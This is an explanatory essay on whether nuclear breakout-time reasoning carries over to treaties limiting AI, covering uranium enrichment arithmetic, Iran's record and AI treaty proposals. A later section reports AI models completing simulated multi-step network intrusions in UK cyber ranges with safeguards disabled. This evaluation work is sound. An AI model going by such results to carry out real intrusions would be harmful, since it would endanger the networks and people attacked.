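# Where the nuclear breakout-time analogy fails for artificial intelligence

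## What breakout time means and how AI policy took it up

Nuclear breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb, counted from the day it decides to do so. Diplomats and analysts have used it mostly to judge limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Since 2023 writers on AI policy have borrowed parts of the reasoning behind it, and in 2026 some of them borrowed the measure itself, asking how long a country that broke an international limit on AI would need to build the kind of system the limit forbids. In both fields the purpose is to work out whether the other parties to an agreement would have time to discover a violation and stop it.

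### Enough material for one bomb

Fissile material is material that can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a bomb. In practice this means either plutonium or uranium that is rich in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to separate the uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238 that makes up nearly all the rest. Fuel for a power reactor needs a few per cent of uranium-235, and a weapon needs about 90%. The same machines can produce both, so a civilian enrichment plant worries a country's neighbours.

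The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check what states do with nuclear material, counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", its accounting figure for one bomb's worth. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the agency, puts it at about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The two figures agree because the 27 kg includes other isotopes, which make up a few per cent of weapons-grade uranium. How fast a state could reach that quantity depends on the number and quality of its centrifuges and how much partly enriched uranium it already holds.

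Breakout time covers producing the material for a nuclear weapon, but not building the weapon. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), by Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson of the Arms Control Association, stresses this limit. A state with enough enriched uranium gas would still have to turn it into metal, shape a core, assemble the other components and fit the result to a missile. The estimate also does not measure intent. By Davenport and Masterson's account, every country has a breakout time, including those with no interest in a bomb. Still, there are practical reasons to measure only the time needed to make the material. This is arguably the hardest and most expensive step, and the later work is easier to hide and harder to measure from outside.

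### The rule that gives the number its use

On its own, a breakout time of eight months is neither good nor bad. It becomes useful in a comparison:

breakout time > detection time + response time

Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other parties know of it, and response time runs from then until their countermeasures take effect. Robert Einhorn (2014) wrote in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* that a deal with Iran should leave enough time between the detection of a breakout and the production of a bomb's worth of material for other countries to take decisive action. A Washington Institute paper on Iran reports that the United States considered one year enough to organise a diplomatic or military response.

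Suppose a state could produce a bomb's worth of uranium at its one declared plant in ten months. Inspectors would need two months to notice and confirm the violation, and the other parties would need five more to agree on a response and carry it out. The response would take effect in month seven, with three months to spare. If the state installed centrifuges that worked twice as fast, breakout time would drop to five months and the same response would come two months too late. Better inspection alone could not fix this, because even if inspectors caught the violation on its first day, the response would take effect only as the state finished. The other parties would have to act faster, or the agreement would have to limit the centrifuges.

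Much of the rule's value lies in deterring a state from starting the race it describes. Einhorn wanted to deter Iran from deciding to build a bomb, so he declined to name one correct breakout time. A shorter breakout time may be acceptable if a government expects early discovery and severe consequences, but a longer one may be necessary if it expects to get away with the attempt for months. A target for breakout time therefore depends on judgements about inspectors and allies as well as technical facts about centrifuges.

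All of this assumes that the violation happens where inspectors are looking. In arms control, breakout strictly means turning a declared plant to forbidden use, while sneak-out means reaching the same goal through secret facilities. Heinonen thought that inspectors would notice an open violation by Iran within about two weeks at worst. If Iran tried to conceal it, laboratory analysis of environmental samples alone could take three months, and sneak-out was the hardest case to detect. A state could also combine the two routes by producing low-enriched uranium in a known plant and then using a small hidden one to finish enriching it. The same Washington Institute fact sheet describes a slower method, "creep-out", in which a state exceeds its limits a little at a time and leaves others to argue over whether a breach has occurred.

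In the invented case, a secret plant might need the same ten months. If foreign intelligence services found it only after eight, two months would remain for a response that takes five. The rule would fail even though the breakout time had not changed. A published breakout estimate for declared sites can therefore be accurate and still falsely reassure people about hidden ones.

### The terms on the AI side

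Compute is the computing capacity, or the number of operations, that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure training compute in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. In a training run, a model learns from a large body of data, which takes more compute than any other stage of development. The run produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Weights are stored in a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that running a model takes much less compute than training it, so someone who steals the weights skips the most compute-intensive step.

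Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. As researchers improve their methods, efficiency rises and developers need less compute to reach the same capability. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that an agreement forbids or treats as dangerous. Examples include the ability to help an amateur create a pandemic virus, or to research and develop better AI systems without human help, known as recursive self-improvement.

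An agreement can put its limit on any of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines limits on training compute with the tracking of chips. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people across the board, but inspectors would count operations and hardware. With uranium, what inspectors measure is closer to what they want to prevent, because 25 kg of uranium-235 is itself close to being the dangerous thing.

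### From counting chips to setting a pause by time

The comparison with nuclear material entered AI policy as an argument about inspection. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, starts from the problem that a data centre can train models for useful or criminal purposes on the same hardware by changing only the code and data, much as a centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. States addressed the nuclear problem with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and tasked the IAEA with checking compliance. Shavit took that arrangement as a precedent for monitoring large training runs, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, worked out how inspectors might account for AI chips using methods similar to those for nuclear material.

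In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Miners and mills turn ore into a uranium concentrate, which is then enriched into low- or high-grade uranium. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which are then used to train a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long and expensive, and outsiders can monitor parts of each. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their supply chain depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list. The appendix uses the term "breakout time" only for uranium, to explain why nuclear inspectors care so much about enrichment capacity.

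The best-known version of the comparison, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is blunter. It proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium, with licences, records of every resale and inspections to confirm that chips remain where their owners declared them. It argues that compute largely determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. That correlation is a good reason to care where the chips are, but it does not establish how much compute a particular dangerous ability requires, which a breakout estimate needs. In the paper, the purpose of chip controls is to keep the hardware away from terrorists and other rogue actors, not to estimate breakout time.

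A chip may not resemble uranium at all. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are where the processing happens, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. If chips are the uranium, a violator has broken out once it has gathered enough of them, but if they are the centrifuges, gathering them is only preparation, and breakout time is how long they must run to produce a forbidden model. Later proposals mostly take the second view and use a capability threshold in place of the 25 kg.

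The same appendix notes that model weights have no good nuclear parallel. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to get one, because a state still needs the material. But someone with the published weights of a capable model and a moderate knowledge of machine learning can avoid most of the compute that the original developer had to buy, so breakout time could be close to zero for a violator who obtains the right weights.

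By 2026 the idea had become part of plans for a pause. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, which, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, would delay superintelligence to 2040. Under the plan the United States and China would declare their compute, admit inspectors to count chips and audit data centres, and confine training runs to audited sites. The economist Li Gan then asked what any such pause needs in order to hold. The condition that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives for a leading country facing a secret advance by a follower is the nuclear rule with new labels:

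detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If the agreed pause will end before the leader could respond, the time left in the pause replaces the left-hand side. Gan takes the link to arms control seriously and cites a 1989 US government assessment that separated collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. But the AI version differs from the nuclear rule in two ways. Its threshold is a rival's position rather than a fixed quantity. And the leader responds by resuming its own development and returning to the race, which leaves the violator's programme running, whereas bombing a centrifuge plant at least stops those centrifuges.

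In September 2026 some advocates of a pause proposed choosing a breakout time first, with two to three years as one suggested minimum, and then setting the permitted level of AI low enough to guarantee it. A treaty that banned dangerous systems but allowed everything just short of them might leave a violator with very little work to do to build one. Under the proposal, negotiators could allow more capable models if they allowed fewer chips. If a better training method leaked, they would have to lower the permitted level.

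In these proposals, AI breakout time is how long a violator would take to obtain a system at the prohibited capability threshold, counted from the decision to violate the agreement and starting with the models, chips and methods available that day. Breakout at a declared site would mean switching a registered data centre from permitted work to a forbidden training run, while sneak-out would mean running a covert project on chips that inspectors do not know about. Gan's catch-up time is the special case in which the threshold is the capability level at which the leading country paused.

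Governments may soon find it useful to know which parts of the nuclear reasoning still apply when the thing to be produced is a capability rather than 25 kg of metal. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but by November the two presidents were publicly at odds over global rules (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Proposals to pace frontier development, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among others, face the objection that a country which holds back its own companies may lose its lead to a foreign rival. Supporters of a verified pause reply that there would be time to catch a cheat, but this depends on an accurate estimate of how long the cheat would need.

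## The nuclear calculation and its record in Iran

A breakout estimate for uranium takes a few lines of arithmetic. An analyst starts with the amount of material needed for one bomb, works out how much enrichment producing it would take, and divides by the enrichment the state's centrifuges can do in a year. American negotiators used the result to decide what to ask of Iran in the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran kept to the deal's limits for several years and then abandoned them, so its programme also provides a record of how breakout estimates work in practice.

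### From 25 kg to a number of months

A centrifuge plant splits the uranium that enters it into two streams. The product contains a larger share of uranium-235 than the feed did, and the waste, which engineers call tails, contains a smaller one. Separative work units (SWU) measure how much sorting the plant has done. To count them, analysts first give each kilogram of uranium a value V that depends only on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

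V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

An even mixture of the two isotopes has a value of zero, and the value rises as the material approaches purity in either one. The separative work is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the product and tails together weigh as much as the feed and contain as much uranium-235. Once an analyst chooses the three enrichment levels, those two conditions determine how much feed each kilogram of product requires.

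Suppose a state feeds in natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, wants a product of 90%, and leaves 0.3% in the tails. Each kilogram of product then takes 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so each kilogram of product costs

1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

A significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, comes to about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing it takes about 5,400 SWU and six tonnes of natural uranium. Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute uses a rounder 5,000 SWU, which matches the formula if the tails contain about 0.35% uranium-235.

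The other half of the calculation is enrichment capacity. Heinonen estimates that Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, performs between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them, for a combined capacity of roughly 3,800 to 5,060 SWU a year. At that rate, producing 5,400 SWU would take 13 to 17 months.

Iran could also keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into the centrifuges, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Fluorine makes up about a third of the weight, so this stock held some 200 kg of uranium. Enriching that much uranium to 3.67% takes about 940 SWU, so a state starting with this stock would have about 4,400 SWU left to do. The permitted centrifuges would need between ten and a half and fourteen months for that. The one year that American officials announced falls inside that range.

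Official estimates also depend on judgements about how fast Iran could rearrange its centrifuges and how many would break as it did so. But the simple division shows the trade-offs negotiators faced. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration compares the inputs to sliders. A deal can allow a larger stock without changing breakout time if it also allows fewer centrifuges. The American negotiators had instructions to raise breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more.

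### Why 20% is most of the way to 90%

The level of enrichment already reached matters far more than one would expect from the percentages. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute published figures from a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first hydrogen weapon test. The figures are for the enrichment work needed per kilogram of 90% product from three starting materials, with tails of 0.4%. The same formula gives the last row of the table, the masses and the times.

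| Starting material | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | SWU per kg of 90% product | SWU for one significant quantity | Time at 5,060 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 8,000 kg | 170.42 | 4,730 | 11 months |
| 3.67% | 760 kg | 63.29 | 1,760 | 4 months |
| 19.75% | 130 kg | 17.70 | 490 | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 4.4 | 120 | 9 days |

A state that holds enough reactor-grade uranium, enriched to 3.67%, has already done more than 60% of the enrichment work needed for one bomb. If the uranium is enriched to 20%, the state has done about 90% of that work, and at 60% it has done about 97%.

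Enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Assuming for simplicity that the plant loses none of the uranium-235, it has to remove about 809 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67% enrichment and another 156 to reach 20%. Only 28 are then left, and removing 27 of them brings the material to 90%. Each stage handles much less uranium than the one before, so going from 20% to 90% takes few machines and little time, even though it accounts for most of the increase in percentage.

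This is why Iran's stockpiles of uranium enriched to 20% before the deal, and to 60% after it, alarmed other governments much more than a larger tonnage of reactor fuel would have.

### The estimates before, during and after the deal

Before an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran was operating more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had produced about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb if enriched further. The Arms Control Association puts its breakout time then at two to three months. Under the agreement, Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted the stock. The final deal removed 98% of Iran's enriched uranium, according to Ernest Moniz, who helped negotiate it as US energy secretary. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence under President Trump, told Congress that Iran's breakout time was about twelve months, much the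 same as the Obama administration's estimate.

That year of warning was temporary. President Obama conceded that by years 13 to 15 breakout time would have shrunk "almost down to zero". The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* described how this could happen without Iran violating the deal. From the ninth year Iran could build 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges, both advanced models, each year. If an IR-6 did the work of 5 IR-1s and an IR-8 the work of 17, as Iranian officials had suggested for the latter, each year's production would add the equivalent of 4,400 IR-1s, or 35,200 after eight years. The 300 kg limit on the stock of enriched uranium would lapse after year 15, and within another year Iran could hold 1,800 kg, enough to make the material for a bomb without using natural uranium. The Center estimated breakout time at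 about ten weeks from year 13 and under three weeks by the end of year 16.

The result depends heavily on the rating of a centrifuge that had hardly operated. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* gives a less alarming account of the middle years, because agreed limits on advanced centrifuges in years 11 to 13 were meant to keep overall capacity steady. But supporters and critics of the deal agreed that breakout time would eventually fall.

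It fell much sooner, because the United States withdrew in May 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2020 Iran held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%, and estimates of the breakout time ranged from three to six months, partly because of uncertainty about several hundred advanced centrifuges. In April 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) records official American estimates of "as little as one week" in March 2022 and "probably less than one week" in May 2025. These figures are plausible given the table above. Once a state has enough uranium at 60%, it can finish a bomb's worth in about seven days with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year, and Henderson thought Iran had probably passed that capacity before it began enriching to 60%.

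State Department officials acknowledged that if Iran had resumed compliance with the deal, its breakout time would have lengthened but stayed below a year, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. The deal's one-year estimate had assumed that if Iran broke the deal, it would start with IR-1 centrifuges and keep using them. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* identifies the production of 60% enriched uranium and the wider use of advanced centrifuges as the two steps most likely to make a one-year breakout time unattainable. Iran could ship out the uranium and dismantle the centrifuges, but its engineers would keep what they had learned.

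### What outsiders have known since the strikes

The IAEA's last detailed estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives a total of 9,874.9 kg. Most of it was enriched to below 5%, but 184.1 kg was at up to 20% and 440.9 kg at up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material. If all 440.9 kg was at the full 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has similarly given ten bombs as the upper limit of what the stock could supply.

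The United States joined the attacks on 22 June 2025, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July. In September it agreed on procedures for bringing inspectors back, but in November it declared the agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Satellite images from March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the large enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. The 2025 campaign had done most of the harm to enrichment. It destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

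The stock of uranium probably fared better than the plants. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the 60% material likely survived the 2025 strikes, and Grossi believes it is still in the country. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that it lay under the rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The IAEA cannot check his account, and in its June report it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of the stock. It had also seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored the 20% and 60% material. American and Iranian officials both say enrichment has not resumed, but the agency cannot confirm that either.

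The count of centrifuges had become unreliable much earlier. Iran ended inspectors' access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021, four years before the bombing, so nobody outside Iran knows how many it built for use elsewhere. Iran also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters reported in Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have complained repeatedly that the agency has lost track of the highly enriched stock, most fully in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran answers that it has no guarantee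 that inspectors' findings won't be used to plan further attacks.

Without those two inputs, the calculation can give almost any answer. If Iran can reach its 60% uranium, a thousand working centrifuges of 5 SWU each could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about nine days, assuming perfect performance. A hundred would need about three months. With no working centrifuges, the material would stay at 60%. Any single breakout time for Iran published since June 2025 depends on a guess about which of these cases is closest to the truth.

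### The case against the number, and the replies

Critics on opposite political sides attacked breakout time long before 2025. A 2015 critique published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) argued that the Obama administration was using a meaningless figure to sell a weak deal. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) was more favourable to diplomacy but also argued that Congress was focusing on the wrong number.

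Crisis Group and the FPRI critic both objected that having enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb falls far short of having a nuclear deterrent. Crisis Group estimated that the remaining work would take 6 to 18 months. A state with an untested design would also want to test it, which would use up the first bomb, so it would need at least two significant quantities and twice the enrichment time. The FPRI critic doubted that even three significant quantities would be enough, given Iran's record of technical failures.

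Breakout time leaves out the work of building a weapon, and official estimates show how much difference this can make. In 2015 American intelligence thought that Iran would need a year to complete that work. Iran could do it while enriching the uranium, so the total was also about a year. In 2022 a State Department official still put weapon-building at about a year, although General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "several months" in 2023. Breakout time fell from a year to a week, while the time to a weapon may have fallen by half or hardly at all.

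Defenders reply that the later work of building a weapon is too easy to hide to serve as a warning. A report described in IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* argued that once Iran had the material, other countries might not detect the remaining work until Iran tested a weapon. If that is right, a government that waits for the weapon-building stage gives up its last dependable warning. This is a good argument for measuring enrichment, but it does not justify treating a one-week breakout time as one week to a bomb.

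Secret sites are a more serious omission. The one-year estimate was based on Iran using its declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use hidden ones. Crisis Group points out that Iran had built both Natanz and Fordow, its underground enrichment plant, in secret and declared them only after Western intelligence agencies exposed them. Moniz answers that Iran could make its dash "maximally secret or maximally fast", but not both. To move as fast as the worst-case estimates, Iran would have to use all its known facilities and material, and inspectors on the ground would notice at once. A plant small enough to hide would be slower, and the deal gave inspectors unusual powers to look for one.

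That reply was strong while Iran held 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. Even if Iran had smuggled the whole stock into a hidden plant, the plant would still have had about 4,400 SWU of work to do. With uranium at 60%, the remaining work is about 120 SWU, so a small plant need not be slow. The more enrichment a state has already done in the open, the less it has to choose between secrecy and speed.

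The record supports the critics on intent. Iran's breakout time was under six months for about four years before the 2015 deal, and Iran did not rush to build a bomb. Breakout time was about a week from 2022 until the strikes, yet the United States still publicly assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. When Iran breached the limits in 2019 and 2020, it told the IAEA in advance and chose steps that it could reverse, which looks more like bargaining than a race for a bomb. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that a short breakout time might be used to justify military strikes, which might in turn persuade Iran to seek a bomb.

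Defenders offered the breakout estimate as an aid to negotiation, never as a measure of intent. A State Department official described it to the Congressional Research Service as "a useful metric to help quantify" American negotiating goals. A treaty can limit centrifuges and enriched uranium, and negotiators need some way to compare one package of limits with another. The estimate can serve that purpose without predicting what Iran's leaders will decide.

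The technical inputs are also uncertain, which a single figure does not show. Crisis Group notes that experts who start from the same data reach different results because they disagree about average centrifuge output and the time needed to reconfigure the machines. In the calculation above, assuming 0.75 rather than 1 SWU per IR-1 is enough to change the breakout time by three and a half months. The output of advanced machines is even less certain, with estimates for the IR-8 ranging from 7 to 17 times that of an IR-1. The FPRI critique adds that Iran might have thousands of IR-2m centrifuges, each worth three to five IR-1s, outside its declared plants. It also questions plans to disconnect surplus machines instead of destroying them, because North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected.

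The deal addressed some of this criticism by limiting Iran's production of enriched uranium to the IR-1 centrifuge. Inspectors had documented the IR-1's output for over a decade, and the United States had reportedly tested the design on its own machines. Breakout estimates are therefore more trustworthy for a programme under such limits than for one that mixes several newer models.

The last dispute is about whether extra months help. Crisis Group thought American air strikes could begin within days of an alarm, so it would make little practical difference whether breakout took six, twelve or twenty-four months. The FPRI critic went further and suggested that Iran might be easier to deter if it knew that a breakout would bring a prompt attack than if it expected a year of negotiation. David Albright, a physicist who has produced many of the public breakout estimates, gives the reason for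 wanting more time, which is that military force is the only response available when the warning is very short. The value of a year therefore depends on whether diplomacy or sanctions could work on a government that has started racing for a bomb.

The nuclear measure itself has all of these faults, and an AI version would share most of them even if chips and models behaved exactly like centrifuges and uranium.

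### Six assumptions behind the number

The nuclear calculation works as well as it does because uranium enrichment has, at least roughly, the physical and political features below. An AI breakout time would need a counterpart for each of them.

1. There is a fixed amount to reach. Everyone can use 25 kg of uranium-235 as the finishing line, whoever the violator is. In reality an experienced designer can manage with less by using more high explosive to compress the core. A beginner may need more because some of the metal goes to waste during manufacture, and any state that wants an arsenal needs several times as much.

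2. Each unit takes a fixed amount of work. For a given feed, product and tails, the formula determines the SWU, and a better centrifuge only does the same work sooner. A violator can still change the tails. If it starts from 3.67% uranium and throws away tails of 2% instead of 0.4%, the work for one bomb falls from about 1,760 to 980 SWU, but it needs nearly twice as much feed. The saving has a limit that outsiders can calculate.

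3. The inputs are conserved and countable. Every gram of uranium-235 in the product was already in the feed, so inspectors can weigh what goes in and what comes out and look for a difference. Nobody can copy a kilogram of uranium. Centrifuges are harder to account for, because a state can make them in ordinary-looking workshops, and both counts fail if inspectors lose access, as they have in Iran.

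4. Compliance holds capacity down. While Iran kept to the deal, its permitted centrifuges and stock stayed level and so did its breakout time. This was true only for as long as the limits lasted. The deal allowed research on better machines, and its schedule would have let capacity grow after the first decade with Iran in full compliance.

5. The product does not speed its own production. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium does nothing to make the centrifuges spin faster or to design better ones. Partly enriched uranium does shorten the next stage, and the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser have called it "stored enrichment work". But a state can spend that stored work only once. Experience comes closer to breaking the assumption, since running one generation of centrifuges helps engineers to build and operate the next.

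6. A response can undo the gain. Other countries can bomb a plant, or persuade the violator to dismantle centrifuges and to dilute its uranium or send it abroad, and the violator must then do much of the work again. Knowledge survives all of these measures. So can the material: after two rounds of strikes Iran may still have most of its 60% uranium, with about 97% of the enrichment work already done.

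## Capability tests and the lack of a fixed threshold

A breakout estimate needs an end point. For uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235. The AI proposals use a capability threshold instead, but thresholds such as recursive self-improvement are hard to locate, and nobody knows what level of measured ability makes a system dangerous. Ability also grows gradually, and faster on some tasks than on others, so there may be no clear moment when a system crosses the threshold. Even if researchers found the dangerous level today, that level would change as defences changed and as people found better ways to run existing models.

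### Writing a threshold down

Developers have tried to define dangerous levels of capability for their own models. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

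This is a serious attempt at a definition, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. When OpenAI first tested its Astra model, before release, it reported only that it could not rule out the Critical level. An inspector with access to a stock of uranium can weigh it and measure its enrichment, but OpenAI had complete access to Astra and still could not tell whether it had reached a threshold the company itself had defined.

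OpenAI later rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical when it launched the model in November 2026 with safeguards meant to stop users from using it for attacks. The rating does not show whether those safeguards are what keeps the model from doing great harm or whether the Critical threshold is well below the level at which great harm becomes likely. Bomb designers could learn from working bombs how much material was enough, but nobody can calibrate an AI threshold this way because the catastrophe it is supposed to precede has not yet happened.

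### From no successes to all of them

The best recent evidence on how AI models gain abilities comes from cyber ranges, simulated company networks that the UK's AI Security Institute builds to test whether models can break in. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had got through.

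The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contains no weak path for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the outcome on 1 December, and Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

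| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The test's designers, who had expert help, did not foresee when models would pass it.

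The conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards is right for a breakout estimate, because a state that had broken a treaty would almost certainly do the same. The missing security team and the head start make the result a less reliable forecast of attacks on actual companies.

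A different test of the same two models suggests that skill grew more gradually than the Zero Energy results imply. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports results on 226 challenges on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a big improvement, but nobody would have guessed from those scores that GPT-5.6 Sol would fail Zero Energy every time and GPT-6 Astra would always pass it.

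Arithmetic shows how both results can be true. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and that a model must complete every step and has the same chance of success at each.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model that improves from 90% to 99% success on the single steps goes from completing the whole attack about once in thirty attempts to nearly three times in four. Real attacks are messier, since some steps are harder than others and a model can often back up and try again, but the same pattern holds for long tasks in general. It makes an approaching threshold hard to see. At 80% and at 90%, ten attempts would most likely all fail, so a tester who recorded only whether the whole attack worked would see no progress until the model was close to succeeding regularly.

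Written tests are similarly poor at distinguishing between models at both ends of the scale. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once the standard measure of language models, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

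Even in the middle of the range, test scores rank two models but don't measure how far apart they are. Enrichment percentages are misleading too, since enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%, but the formula for separative work converts any percentage into the work that remains. Test scores have no such formula, so when a model is 80% of the way to a dangerous score, nearly all the work may remain, or almost none.

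### Once, or every time

Abilities are also uneven, even within hacking. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run but did not solve 140 of the 226 hacking challenges that Irregular set it. A single level of "AI ability" that a country either reaches or fails to reach describes this poorly.

A model that can do something once may not do it reliably. The newer Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. If testers count a task as passed when a model completes it at least once, then after enough attempts a model that succeeds one time in ten will get the same mark as one that never fails. If they require success on every attempt, the two models will get opposite marks.

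The standard a treaty should use depends on the danger. Counting a single success suits an attack on a power company, because the attacker needs to get in only once and can discard failed attempts. An AI system that runs a research programme without people should be tested for reliability, since it must be right repeatedly, or at least notice when it is wrong. A violator might meet the two standards a long time apart, so anyone estimating breakout time would have to specify which one they meant.

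### More time and better tools

Unlike the enrichment level of a uranium stockpile, a trained model's capability can increase when someone finds a better way to use it, even if its weights stay the same.

The simplest way to get more out of a language model is to give it more time. It produces its output in small pieces, each depending on the ones before, so with more time it can write out intermediate steps, test an idea and try another if the first fails. With access to a terminal, it can also run a program and read the error message instead of guessing whether the program works. In Zero Energy, according to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Developers can also write better software around a model, to keep notes for it or divide a job among several copies.

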